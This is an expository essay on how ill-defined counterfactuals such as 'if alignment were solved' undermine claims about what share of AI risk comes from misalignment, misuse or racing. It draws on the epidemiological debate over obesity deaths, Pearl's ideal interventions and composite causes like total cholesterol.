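# Ill-defined counterfactuals in attributing AI risk: "if alignment were solved", "if there were no race"

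## How a share of AI risk is attributed to one cause

An attribution of risk is a claim about how much of a danger is due to one cause. People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often make such claims. A typical one is that "most AI risk comes from misalignment", which means AI systems pursuing aims that their developers or users did not intend. The risk in question is usually existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential.

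Other people name misuse or racing as the cause. Misuse is harm that results from what people decide to do with AI, even when the systems follow instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* classes as misuse both intentional harm, such as developing AI-enabled weapons, and reckless deployment without adequate safeguards. Racing means that developers or states give up safety for speed because they fear a rival will get ahead.

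The claim "most AI risk comes from misalignment" compares two worlds, though it has the same grammar as a plain description like "most of the island's electricity comes from wind". It means that if misalignment were gone, most of the risk would be gone too. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. One of the two worlds is ours, but the claim doesn't specify the other, and many worlds would fit. Misalignment is absent from a world where researchers found a reliable way to give AI systems the right aims, but also from a world where nobody built powerful AI at all.

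Published estimates can leave unclear which causes they cover. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one from "unaligned" AI at about 1 in 10. Michael Aird asked what "unaligned" includes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Ord finds it most plausible that AI would take control of the future, but he also mentions people gradually handing more power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful ones. Aird could not tell whether Ord had counted these other scenarios in his 1 in 10. If the estimate includes misuse, it doesn't show how much of the risk is due to misalignment.

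### The formula

The arithmetic behind a claim of this kind is short:

Attributed share = (actual risk − risk after the change) ÷ actual risk

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and thinks it would be 5% if there were no misalignment. On her estimates, the share of the risk attributed to misalignment is (20 − 5) ÷ 20, or 75%.

Her 20% is much easier to defend than her 5%, though. The 20% is her estimate for the actual world, and if someone challenges it she can point to that world's companies, governments and machines. The 5% is an estimate for a world that nobody has described. Nobody has said who has the aligned systems there, what the owners want from them, how alignment came about, or whether it came in time. Someone who pictures these details differently might put the remaining risk at 15%, even if the two agree about everything in the actual world. The share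 is then 25%, and "most" is false.

In statistics, an intervention is a change, real or imagined, that sets a cause to a chosen value, and a potential outcome is what would happen if the cause were set to that value. A patient offered a drug has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it, and the doctor sees only one. In medicine, researchers can estimate the missing outcome from other patients, at least if the treated and untreated groups are otherwise alike. Epidemiologists use the formula above to calculate what fraction of a disease is due to a cause such as smoking. They subtract the rate among non-smokers from the rate in the whole population, then divide the result by the rate in the whole population.

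We can compare smokers with non-smokers, but we have no group of Earths without misalignment to compare with ours. We therefore have to estimate the risk after the change by describing the change and arguing about what would follow, and we can't make that argument without the description. Having plenty of data does not always solve this problem. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made the same complaint about deaths attributed to obesity, even though data on body weight are plentiful.

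Some counterfactual claims about AI don't need a number. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that "even if we solve alignment" people could still cause a catastrophe through how they choose to use AI. This requires only that some danger remain after alignment, no matter how much. It also assumes that somebody builds the AI, since a world without AI would be free of this kind of misuse too. A claim containing "most" depends on how much danger remains.

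### Shares that do not add up to 100%

An attributed share is easy to confuse with a tally of possible futures by what went wrong. If misaligned systems cause a catastrophe in 15 of 100 futures and misuse causes one in another 5, misalignment accounts for 15 of the 20 catastrophes, which is again 75%.

If misalignment is removed, the 15 futures it would have ended still face misuse. In the original tally, misuse ended 5 of the 85 futures that misalignment did not, or about 5.9%. If misuse ends the other 15 at the same rate, the risk after the change is 5.9% rather than 5%, and the share attributed to misalignment is 71% rather than 75%. This gap hardly matters here, but it widens as the other dangers grow, because a future saved from one danger is then more likely to be ended by another.

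The tally also works only if every catastrophe has a single cause, and many of the feared ones would have several. Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* describes how countries might race to develop more powerful AI and pay less attention to safety, making a dangerously misaligned system more likely. A catastrophe caused by such a system belongs under both racing and misalignment, and might also belong under misuse if that includes reckless deployment.

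Comparing worlds works better here. If ending the race would reduce the risk from 20% to 10%, racing's share is 50%. Misalignment's share is still 75%. The two shares can add up to 125% because removing either cause would prevent some of the same catastrophes, which count toward both shares. So misalignment's 75% share does not limit racing's share to 25%.

The essay *Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk* argues against treating misalignment as the main part of AI risk ("high order bit" is programmers' slang for the part of a number that counts most). Its main claim is that AI short of human-level generality will let malicious people do serious harm well before fully general AI can do it through misalignment. That may be right, and it is a good reason to prepare for misuse early, but the danger that arrives first can still be the smaller one. To work out misuse's share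 of the risk, one would again need to describe a world without misuse and estimate the danger left in it.

### Ord's risk factors

The reference entry *Existential risk factor* credits Toby Ord with the idea of a factor that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one on its own. Ord measures the size of a factor by comparing worlds with and without it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview of March 2020, he imagines a button that guarantees no great-power war this century, and estimates that pressing it would remove something like a tenth of all existential risk. If the total risk is 1 in 6, that is a reduction of 1 in 60, from about 16.7% to 15%.

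On this approach, a factor's contribution is the risk with the factor at its present level minus the risk with it at its minimum. Dividing that difference by the actual risk gives the attributed share, here 10%. Ord says these shares need not add up to 100%, because the factors overlap. Each button has its full effect only if nobody has pressed the others.

The minimum of great-power war could mean a century without open war, a century without cold war, or a century in which no great power fears another. If one counts wars, the minimum is zero, but Ord's examples in the interview don't settle what counts as a war. He lists the two World Wars and then, with a "perhaps", the Cold War, in which the superpowers never fought each other openly. A moment later he attributes the percentage point or so to the current threat of war.

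Ord's reasons for the drop in risk fit the friendliest version of a world without great-power war. He says countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, which they would do if they trusted one another. But states may also avoid war for a hundred years because each fears the others' arsenals, in which case they would keep building weapons and cooperate poorly. Effective Thesis notes that conflict between major powers can damage coordination against other threats even without war. There might also be no great-power war because one power has subdued all the others, which would bring its own dangers. "Definitely no great power war" is true in each of these worlds, but Ord's guess that risk would drop by a tenth is about only one of them.

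This may not matter much for his purpose. He wants people who worry about asteroids to take seriously those who work on relations between China and America. He puts the asteroid risk at far below 1% over a century, so a rough figure for a fairly friendly peace is enough.

The same gap is wider in his remarks on climate change. In the interview he imagines that we could "somehow" get through the next century without climate change being an issue. He guesses that as a risk factor it contributes between 0.1% and 1%, partly because the altruists who now fight it could work on other problems, and governments could use their willingness to cooperate on something else. That benefit depends on how the problem is solved, which "somehow" leaves out. His reasoning holds if the problem disappears without effort or expense, but if countries got rid of it through decades of hard bargaining and spending,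 the altruists and diplomats would have been busy the whole time.

Ord says that for any kind of thing we can imagine, we can ask, "What if you didn't have it?" The question has one answer only if there is one way of not having it, or if the different ways lead to about the same risk.

People also act on these figures. *A critique of The Precipice*, written about the book's sixth chapter by four participants in a red-teaming exercise, quotes Ord's view that the importance of an existential risk is usually the amount it contributes to total risk. It also quotes his "Principle of Proportionality", which says that the world should divide its resources among risks in proportion to their contributions when the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable. The four complain that Ord doesn't justify the rule and makes little effort to estimate tractability. Applying the rule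 also requires knowing the contributions, and the contribution of a cause like misalignment or racing depends on which counterfactual world is used for comparison.

### Uncertainty, impossibility and ambiguity

An attribution can go wrong in several ways that look alike from outside.

In cases of plain uncertainty, the change is clear but its effect is unknown. Suppose a law, in force everywhere from 1 January 2028, forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computing power. It might give safety researchers time, or it might drive the work into secret laboratories. People could disagree about how it would affect the risk, but they would all mean the same law, and evidence could change their minds. *A critique of The Precipice* bases much of its objection to Ord's numbers on this kind of uncertainty: existential catastrophes have no precedent, forecasters get little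 or no feedback on them, and experts in a field often predict worse than simple rules do. These objections are serious, and they would be just as serious if everyone specified every change exactly.

An impossible change may be useless as a policy and still have a clear meaning. Suppose that at midnight every person on Earth forgot all they knew about neural networks. This could not happen, but we can still say a fair amount about what would follow. For example, existing models would go on running, and nobody would know how to train the next one. Physicists work out in the same way what would happen to the tides if the Moon vanished. The difficulty with Ord's great-power example is that several different buttons could carry the same label, not that the buttons are, as he calls them, magical.

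That last difficulty is ambiguity, because the words do not settle which change the speaker means. "If there were no race" could describe a treaty that every developer keeps or a world in which one company has bought all the others. Each of these is a version, meaning one of several concrete ways to bring about what the vague description names. Two people could agree on every fact about AI, and on the risk under both the treaty and the monopoly, and still attribute different shares of the risk to racing because each had a different version in mind. They would think they disagreed about AI. Asking what each of them meant would probably resolve the disagreement, but more research would not.

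A forecaster who treats the versions of the counterfactual as another uncertainty and averages over them still has to choose weights. She might weight each version by how likely it is to come about, or by how much a funder could do to promote it, and the two weightings can give different answers. In choosing between them, she is already specifying which change she means.

"If alignment were solved" may have all three faults. It is ambiguous, some of its versions may be impossible, and the effects of the rest are uncertain. The discussion below focuses on ambiguity, because nobody can judge whether a change is possible, or estimate its effects, before knowing which change is meant.

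## The obesity argument for specified interventions

Epidemiologists met this kind of ambiguity in estimates of deaths from obesity. *Annual deaths attributable to obesity in the United States*, published before Hernán and Taubman wrote, put the number at about 280,000. The estimate rose to about 325,000 when the comparison of death rates came only from nonsmokers. This correction was reasonable because smokers tend to be thinner and to die younger, which makes thinness look more dangerous than it is. But it only changes which people are compared and doesn't specify how the obese people would have become thin.

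Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman built their objection on that gap in "Does obesity shorten life?" (2008). The studies they had in mind measure obesity by the body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Researchers usually call an adult obese at an index of 30 or more. Someone 1.75 metres tall weighs about 92 kilograms at an index of 30 and about 61 at an index of 20. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

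1. A causal effect is a difference between potential outcomes, such as a person's chance of dying at a BMI of 30 and at a BMI of 20.
2. A potential outcome is definite only if the intervention that would bring it about is definite.
3. People can lower their BMI in several ways.
4. Two of these ways can bring a person to the same BMI and leave them with different chances of dying.
5. So "the effect of obesity on mortality" has no single value.

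Most researchers who study causes with statistics accept that an effect is a difference between potential outcomes. They disagree more about whether those outcomes must be tied to a definite intervention. Hernán and Taubman point out that in an observational study, where researchers record what people do without assigning them to anything, nobody knows how each subject reached a BMI of 20. They therefore call the outcome "when assigned to a BMI of 20" "too vague a concept". Hernán's later paper "Does water kill?" examines how definite an intervention must be.

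Whether different methods of reaching a BMI of 20 carry different risks is a medical question. Exercise strengthens the heart even in people who lose no weight. Liposuction removes fat from under the skin but does not benefit the heart, and it adds the risks of surgery. Cancer also causes weight loss. If every method changed the chance of dying by the same amount, leaving the method unspecified would be harmless.

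Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, illustrate the argument with hypothetical numbers, although they reject it. On Hernán and Taubman's view, they write, one can't say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year, only that exercise could prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, diet 50,000, the two together 120,000, and liposuction none. The number of preventable deaths in the same population, with the same death rate, thus ranges from zero to 120,000 depending on the intervention.

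In *Paper 1*, Jones (2024) summarises Hernán and Taubman's illustration, which uses three imagined randomised trials. One assigns people to an exercise programme, another to a diet, and the third to both, and each has a control group that carries on as usual. BMI and mortality fall in all three, but mortality falls by a different amount in each. An official can now pick the programme that prevents the most deaths, but she still doesn't know "the effect of obesity", because each trial measured the effect of a programme.

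An observational study can compare the death rates of obese and non-obese people and report the effect of obesity as one number. This weaker kind of study then seems to have answered a question that three randomised trials could not. Hernán and Taubman say this is because the observational analyst has not specified an intervention. Jones describes two ways to specify one. The analyst can assume that all ways of changing BMI affect mortality equally, which is unlikely to be true, or imagine a complicated intervention that gives obese people the same mixture of habits and circumstances as non-obese people, which is unlikely to be feasible.

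The argument remains disputed. On his page at the Harvard School of Public Health, Hernán lists the effect of obesity on mortality among questions that people take for granted but that aren't good scientific questions. Vandenbroucke and colleagues reply that "exercise" is open to the same complaint, because running and boxing may also have different effects. In *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, a 2025 handbook chapter, Didelez writes that it is debated whether an ill-defined causal question can lead to a valid or even useful answer. She notes that no trial can assign people a BMI directly, though it can assign them things that change BMI, such as school activity programmes. Researchers still publish estimates of obesity's effects. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases* estimates how much disease in Belgium would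 disappear if overweight people lost weight, and states in its conclusions that the results depend on the assumption Hernán and Taubman think obesity studies violate.

### Consistency

That assumption is consistency. Write A for the cause, here a person's BMI, and Y for the outcome, here whether the person dies within ten years. Y(a) is the potential outcome if something set A to the value a. Consistency is then the condition:

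If A = a, then Y = Y(a).

Under the consistency assumption, what happened to a person with a BMI of 20 is what would have happened if an intervention had set her BMI to 20. Researchers rely on this assumption whenever they use observed deaths as evidence about what an intervention would do. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two claims: that the treatment has no hidden versions, and that the outcome that arises naturally is the same as the one that arises from intervention.

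Suppose Ruth has a BMI of 20 because she runs, and is alive ten years later. If "set her BMI to 20" means "make her run", her potential outcome is survival and the condition holds. If it means an operation that would have killed her, her potential outcome is death and the condition fails. Ruth has two potential outcomes for one BMI, so Y(20) doesn't refer to anything in particular until someone says which method they mean. (Judea Pearl disagrees about the status of the rule. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* he calls it a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, which holds even when versions have side effects.)

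One can repair the notation by adding the version. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome if A took the value a by means k. Consistency becomes:

If A = a and the person followed version k, then Y = Y(a, k).

This holds for Ruth, whose survival is her outcome at a BMI of 20 by running. But she now has as many potential outcomes at that BMI as there are ways of reaching it. They reduce to one only if Y(a, k) is the same for every k, a condition that VanderWeele calls treatment variation irrelevance. Whether it holds can depend on the outcome, since dieting and liposuction might give a man the same waist size but affect his heart differently.

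### The average over versions

VanderWeele and Hernán accept that a treatment with several versions can still have a usable effect. A patient deciding on surgery often can't choose the surgeon, so she wants to know the average result across the surgeons she might get. A health service is in the same position, because its best surgeon can't perform every operation.

In the surgery example a patient is assigned to surgery first and to a surgeon afterwards. With body weight the order is reversed: the running or dieting comes first and the BMI follows. For cases like this VanderWeele and Hernán prove that the ordinary estimate is a weighted average. Leaving out other differences between people, the formula is:

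E(Y | A = a) = Σ E(Y(k)) × P(K = k | A = a)

The left side is the death rate observed among people with BMI a. On the right, E(Y(k)) is the death rate if everyone followed version k, and P(K = k | A = a) is the fraction of people with BMI a who actually followed version k. The sum runs over all versions. The formula holds if consistency holds for each version and if people who follow different versions are otherwise alike in their chances of dying. If they differ in characteristics such as age or income, the analyst applies the formula within each group of similar people and then averages over the groups.

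In each of two hypothetical towns, 10% of obese people die within ten years. People can avoid obesity only through exercise or diet. With exercise 4% would die in that time, and with diet 7% would. In the active town, 70% of the non-obese people exercise and 30% diet, so their death rate is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 7%, or 4.9%. In the dieting town, 20% exercise and 80% diet, so the rate is 6.4%. The attributed shares below are percentages of the deaths among obese people.

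| What replaces obesity | Death rate after the change | Attributed share |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise for everyone | 4% | 60% |
| The active town's mixture | 4.9% | 51% |
| The dieting town's mixture | 6.4% | 36% |
| Diet for everyone | 7% | 30% |

Researchers in the active town would report that obesity causes 51% of deaths among obese people, while those in the other town would report 36%. Both would be right about their own town, and they might waste years looking for a biological difference between the towns. If the mayor of the active town paid for a diet programme because of the 51% figure, even a completely successful programme would prevent only 30% of these deaths. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) discusses this difficulty, using "prevention of obesity" as its example of a treatment that can be implemented in many ways.

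The 10% death rate among obese people may also be an average. Perhaps 90% of them take no exercise and have a death rate of 10.5%, while the other 10% are fit and have a rate of 5.5%. These fit obese people do better than the thin dieters at 7%, even though thin people do better on average in both towns. VanderWeele and Hernán warn more generally that "treatment is on average better than control" always depends on how people currently come to get one version or another. A version of the control could be better than every version of the treatment and go unnoticed because few people get it.

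VanderWeele and Hernán also apply the formula to data from 229 older adults in Chicago. People who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale running from 20 to 80 later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85), after adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier symptoms and other characteristics. If the adjustment was sufficient, which they doubt, the 2.44 points estimate the difference between the two arms of a hypothetical trial. Each person in one arm would receive a level of loneliness drawn at random from those found among similar lonely people, while the other arm would draw from similar people who are less lonely. They say that nobody could realistically carry out such an intervention. A single figure for the effect of obesity has the same sort of meaning. It describes what would have happened if obese people had lived like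 the people whose habits supply its weights, many of whom were never obese. That may be a poor guide to what happens when an obese 50-year-old loses weight.

An analyst who dislikes the observed weights can specify others. VanderWeele and Hernán take an example from Taubman and colleagues, who asked how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. Under one rule, people who now do less than 30 minutes do exactly 30. Under another, each of them does as many minutes as a randomly chosen similar person who already does 30 or more. A man who exercises for 10 minutes would go up to 30 under the first rule, but might go up to 75 under the second. Both rules have everyone exercising for at least 30 minutes, yet the amount of heart disease could differ between them, so the question has one answer only once the analyst has chosen a rule.

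It also matters whether the cause or its absence comes in several versions. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, a study of liver transplants, treats donor livers of differing quality as versions of one treatment, while going without a transplant has a single version. VanderWeele and Hernán show that when the absence has only one version, researchers can estimate what a treatment did to the people who had it without knowing which version each of them had. Attributing deaths to a cause is a task of this kind, because it means estimating how people who had the cause would have fared without it. Smoking comes close to meeting the condition, since smokers differ in what and how much they smoke but never having smoked is nearly a single version. Obesity does not, because people who are not obese include both marathon runners and people dying of cancer.

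### Exchangeability and positivity

Hernán and Taubman argue further that a vague intervention undermines two other conditions that researchers need. Exchangeability means that the groups being compared would have had the same risk if they had received the same treatment. Positivity means that every kind of person in the study has some chance of receiving each treatment. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Hernán and James Robins, shows where the conditions enter in a proof of three steps. L stands for the characteristics that the researchers have measured, and each sum runs over the values of L:

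E(Y(a)) = Σ E(Y(a) | L) × P(L)

= Σ E(Y(a) | A = a, L) × P(L)

= Σ E(Y | A = a, L) × P(L)

The top line splits the population into groups with the same characteristics. The middle line replaces everyone in a group with those members who actually had treatment a. This is justified because exchangeability makes those members representative of their group, and positivity ensures that there are some. The bottom line, the only one researchers can calculate, replaces their potential outcomes with their observed ones, which requires consistency.

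In the book's example, 13 of 20 imaginary patients receive a heart transplant. Two-thirds of the patients in critical condition die and a quarter of the others do, with or without a transplant, so the transplant makes no difference among patients in the same condition. But doctors give transplants more often to critical patients, which makes transplants look harmful when all patients are compared together. The death rate is 54% with a transplant (7 of 13) and 43% without one (3 of 7).

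Here the analyst knew what to adjust for because she knew the treatment and could ask what led doctors to give it. If the treatment were a BMI of 20, she would have to ask what leads people to run, diet, smoke or fall ill, and which of those causes also affect their chance of dying. Jones notes that the list becomes vast. VanderWeele and Hernán add that a researcher who doesn't know the underlying treatment will find it hard to judge whether she has adjusted for everything relevant.

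For some characteristics, such as exercise, she can't even say whether adjusting is right. If she adjusts for exercise, she compares obese and thin people who exercise equally, so she can't use the result to predict what would happen if obese people became thin by exercising. If she doesn't adjust for it, her result is a poor guide to the effects of liposuction, because the thin people in her data also exercise more. The correct choice depends on the intervention, so more data on exercise wouldn't settle it.

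Positivity is harder to satisfy because the list is long. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,024 groups, and twenty divide them into more than a million. With twenty, a study of 100,000 people must leave over 90% of the groups empty, and many of the rest will contain only obese or only thin people. The analyst has to fill these gaps by extrapolating from other groups. More subjects wouldn't help in some groups, for example if a rare genetic disorder makes everyone who has it obese.

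### A future with no observed weights

Epidemiologists can give a vague question about obesity a default answer, even if nobody has thought about the different ways of being or becoming thin. They can average over the ways thin people actually became or stayed thin, weighted by how common each one is. That average may be of little use to a mayor planning a diet programme, but it describes an actual population.

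No population has eliminated misalignment by any route, so there are no observed proportions for weighting the routes. AI risk is also the harder case because, as with "not obese", the absence of the cause can take several forms. Past arms races and treaties might suggest some weights for the versions of "no race", but they concerned other technologies, so a forecaster would have to argue that AI is similar.

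She can still use the weighted average if she chooses the weights herself. In the earlier example, the actual risk is 20%, and the risk without misalignment is either 5% or 15%. If she gives the 5% case a weight of 90%, the average is 6%, and misalignment accounts for 70% of the actual risk. A colleague who gives that case a weight of 10% gets an average of 14% and a share of 30%. The towns' researchers could have explained their different results by surveying how people in each town stayed thin, but the forecasters have no population to survey.

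## Pearl's reply and its limit for composite causes

Researchers need to weight the ways of becoming thin only if the effect of obesity depends on which way people take. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that it doesn't. His paper *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) borrows Hernán and Taubman's title but rejects their conclusion. He attributes the different death rates after exercise and dieting to side effects, meaning effects on the outcome that don't pass through the cause being changed. For example, exercise benefits the heart directly, and that benefit isn't part of the effect of obesity.

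Pearl writes causal effects with his do operator. P(death | BMI = 20) is the death rate among people who happen to have a BMI of 20. P(death | do(BMI = 20)) is the death rate that would result from an ideal intervention, one that set everyone's BMI to 20 and affected their chances of dying only through BMI. No doctor can intervene on body weight this way, so Pearl imagines an experimenter called Lady Nature who can. She might raise the fat content of a certain muscle by 1% without changing the person's diet or habits, and the body would respond to the extra fat as it always has. Pearl argues that our inability to copy her doesn't make the change vague. In a 2015 blog version of the paper, he compares Hernán and Taubman's reasoning to saying that stars don't move because telescopes have imperfections.

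This definition also explains why Pearl calls consistency a theorem in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*. He represents the world by a list of equations, one for each variable. In a small model of Ruth, the runner with a BMI of 20, one equation would give her BMI from her diet and exercise, and another would give her survival from her BMI, diet and exercise. To find out what would happen at a BMI of 20, one replaces the equation for BMI with "BMI = 20", leaves the rest alone and solves. Ruth's BMI is already 20, so the new equation gives the same value as the old one. The solution therefore can't change, and her potential outcome is what actually happened to her.

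The philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals gives the same result. On his account, to find out what would happen if Ruth's BMI were 20, we look at the possible world most like ours in which it is 20. Her BMI is actually 20, so that world is our own. The operation that would have killed Ruth is not a counterexample to Pearl's view, because it would have changed more than her BMI.

Side effects can account for large differences between studies. In the two-town example, the death rate was 10% among obese people, 4% with exercise and 7% with diet. Suppose that, even in people who lost no weight, exercise would lower the rate from 10% to 6.5% and the diet would lower it to 9.5%, and that these benefits add to the benefit of being thinner. Weight loss then accounts for 2.5 percentage points of each reduction. An ideal intervention on BMI would lower the death rate to 7.5%, so 25% of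 deaths would be attributed to obesity. The shares calculated earlier for these towns ranged from 30% to 60% because each included some of the separate benefits of exercise or diet.

### Tyre pressure and smoking

Pearl's clearest example of a cause that nobody can change on its own is the air pressure in a tyre. By the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, the pressure P depends on the volume V, the amount of gas n and the temperature T (R is a constant), so the only way to change the pressure is to change one of those three. If the volume stays the same, a mechanic can raise the pressure by 10% by pumping in 10% more air, or by heating the air from 300 to 330 kelvin (about 27 to 57 degrees Celsius). Heating might also soften the rubber as a side effect. Yet people talk about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride without saying how the pressure changed. Pearl makes the same point about blood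 pressure, which doctors measure and discuss because they think it affects the body, whatever made it high.

His other main example is smoking. He says that no legal or educational measure available today can stop people smoking, but a government can stop cigarette advertising, so researchers might run an experiment on advertising. Pearl argues that they would still want to use it to estimate the effect of smoking on cancer, because that effect is a stable fact of biology, while the effect of advertising depends on how easily people in a given society are persuaded. Knowing the effect of smoking helps to predict the results of many policies in many countries. For example, if smoking had no effect on cancer, higher cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer rates.

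Pearl first used this example against the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. She had objected that a real policy changes many things at once, so policymakers usually need to know more than the effect of an ideal intervention. He replied that his method can handle those policies too, as long as someone describes the other changes explicitly in the model.

Knowing the effect of an ideal intervention can also help researchers decide where to look for treatments. In the comments under his blog post, Pearl imagines learning that one extra unit of obesity by itself shortens life by 20 years. He would then want to find a way to lose weight, even one with side effects. If the figure were 0.1 years, he would call off the search, because a perfect drug would add only about a month of life per unit. This is a good argument that "the effect of obesity alone" can be worth knowing even if nobody can produce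 it alone.

Pearl accepts that some interventions have no single effect, such as "paint the wall red or blue" and "exercise at least half an hour each day". He says that these "A or B" actions yield a range of values unless one adds further assumptions. But he thinks "set BMI to 20" names one change, which people can bring about with several imperfect tools.

### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward set out what makes an intervention ideal. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, restates his conditions and treats them as roughly equivalent to Pearl's do. In plain words, an ideal intervention on X, with Y as the outcome, meets three conditions:

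- It takes over control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- It affects Y only through X.
- It has no statistical connection with anything else that affects Y by another route.

A weight-loss programme could violate any of these conditions. If a doctor only advises her patients to lose weight, their genes and appetites still influence what they weigh. If she makes them exercise, the exercise protects their hearts directly. If she enrols only her healthiest patients, they would have lived longer anyway. Tossing a coin to decide who takes a drug comes much closer to meeting the conditions, at least if everyone follows their assignment. The toss then determines who takes the drug, affects them in no other way, and is unrelated to how ill they were.

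An ideal intervention only has to be conceivable, like the vanishing Moon mentioned earlier. In one of Woodward's examples, the Moon's distance from the Earth doubles, and under Newton's theory its tidal pull would fall to about an eighth of its present strength.

Researchers can sometimes learn what an ideal intervention would do from one that breaks a condition. If they know how much exercise reduces deaths among people who lose no weight, they can subtract that reduction, as in the calculation above. Dong complains that Hernán and Taubman never consider whether the effect of obesity would vary under ideal interventions. If all the variation between exercise and diet comes from side effects, obesity may be a legitimate cause that is hard to study. If body fat itself leads to disease in very different ways, the effect of obesity may vary even without side effects. Which of these is true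 is a question for physiologists, and Dong doesn't claim to know the answer.

### Total cholesterol

Some causes have different effects depending on how they are set, even when the method of setting them has no side effects. The standard example is total cholesterol, a composite cause, meaning a variable that sums several components with different effects. Its two main components are low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which in this example protects against it.

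Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use invented numbers for this example. HDL and LDL can each be low or high. In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, and the two are independent. Total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of them is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Fraction of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
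| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

The population's overall risk is 48.4%. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium would make the risk 10% if they all had high HDL and low LDL, or 80% if they all had low HDL and high LDL. By the formula for the attributed share, the same change in total cholesterol would either remove 79% of the risk or increase it by 65%.

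Lady Nature's delicacy doesn't help here. Suppose she has a patient with low HDL, low LDL and a 40% risk, and she wants to raise his total cholesterol to medium while changing nothing else. She has to raise either HDL, which lowers his risk to 10%, or LDL, which raises it to 80%. She can't attribute the difference to side effects, because the total consists of HDL and LDL. As Dong points out, holding LDL fixed while changing the total doesn't help, since that is an intervention on HDL.

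By Pearl's standard, "set total cholesterol to medium" is an "A or B" action, and he accepts that such actions have a range of effects. He also agrees that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which he says should ideally be a vector of many factors. In the blog version he assumes in passing that researchers could agree on the factors. If they did, and gave each factor a value, his ideal intervention would be definite. But "a BMI of 20" doesn't give each factor a value, and two people with that BMI can differ in how much fat they carry and where.

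An appendix to Pearl's paper quotes an encyclopedia article on cholesterol to show that medical writers describe states of the body more often than ways of changing them. The quotation supports that point, but the article soon replaces "abnormal cholesterol levels" with a phrase about high LDL and low HDL that it calls more proper, and the medical explanation depends on those components.

A randomised trial could easily hide the problem. Spirtes and Scheines note that a trial on total cholesterol would use one drug or diet and report one result, with no sign that another drug might have given the opposite result. They think an analyst who knows only the total could properly give the whole range of effects, assign probabilities to the possible mixtures, or answer "can't tell". Giving just one of the possible values would be misleading. Dong suggests that if nobody knew about LDL and HDL, contradictory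 trial results might be the first clue that the total was a bad variable.

Making the groups in a study more alike doesn't solve this either. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) mostly examines the ideal setting, in which people at different levels of a combined treatment are otherwise comparable. Even there, the effect of a small increase in the total can be hard to interpret, because a higher total may not mean more of each component. For example, someone with 1 unit of LDL and 4 of HDL has more total cholesterol than someone with 3 units of LDL and 1 of HDL, but less LDL, which is the harmful kind.

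One could try to take the mixture from observed data, as with the two towns. Among people with a medium total, 27% have the safe mixture and 73% the dangerous one, so their average risk is about 61%. That is higher than the risk for people with low totals (40%) or high totals (30%), a pattern that would be puzzling without knowing about HDL.

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out a further danger in this approach. If "setting" the total just means waiting until the world produces components that add up to it, nobody has intervened on anything. Suppose neither component affected the heart, but some gene raised both LDL and the risk of heart disease. An analyst who waited would find different rates of heart disease at different totals and wrongly report that cholesterol affects the heart.

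### Averages that have no single effect

With a composite cause, even the direction of causation can be unclear. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, show this with an abstract model of four variables and two averages. To make it concrete, imagine a country with a north and a south of equal size. In the north, employers set wages to match prices. In the south, shops set prices to match wages. In index points:

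Northern wages = northern prices

Southern prices = southern wages

Prices and wages start at 10 in both regions, so the average price and the average wage are also 10. Suppose the government wants to raise the average price by 1 and see what happens to the average wage. It could raise prices by 2 in one region, by 1 in both, or use some other combination. If it sets southern prices by decree, shops there no longer base their prices on wages, and southern wages don't change.

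| What the government does to prices | Average price | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| Raises northern prices by 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Raises southern prices by 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Raises both by 1 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Raises northern prices by 6, cuts southern prices by 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Cuts northern prices by 2, raises southern prices by 4 | 11 | 9 |

The same one-point rise in the average price increases the average wage by 1 if the government raises only northern prices, and leaves it unchanged if the government raises only southern prices. In general, if northern prices change by a, the average wage changes by a/2. The government can always adjust southern prices to keep the average rise at one point, so a can take any value, and so can "the effect of a one-point rise in the average price". The government changes only prices in each case, so side effects can't explain the variation.

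An economist who experiments only in the north will find that changing prices there moves both national averages, while changing wages there moves only the average wage. She will conclude that prices drive wages. Her colleague in the south will find the reverse. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the direction of causation between the averages depends on the available actions as well as on the system.

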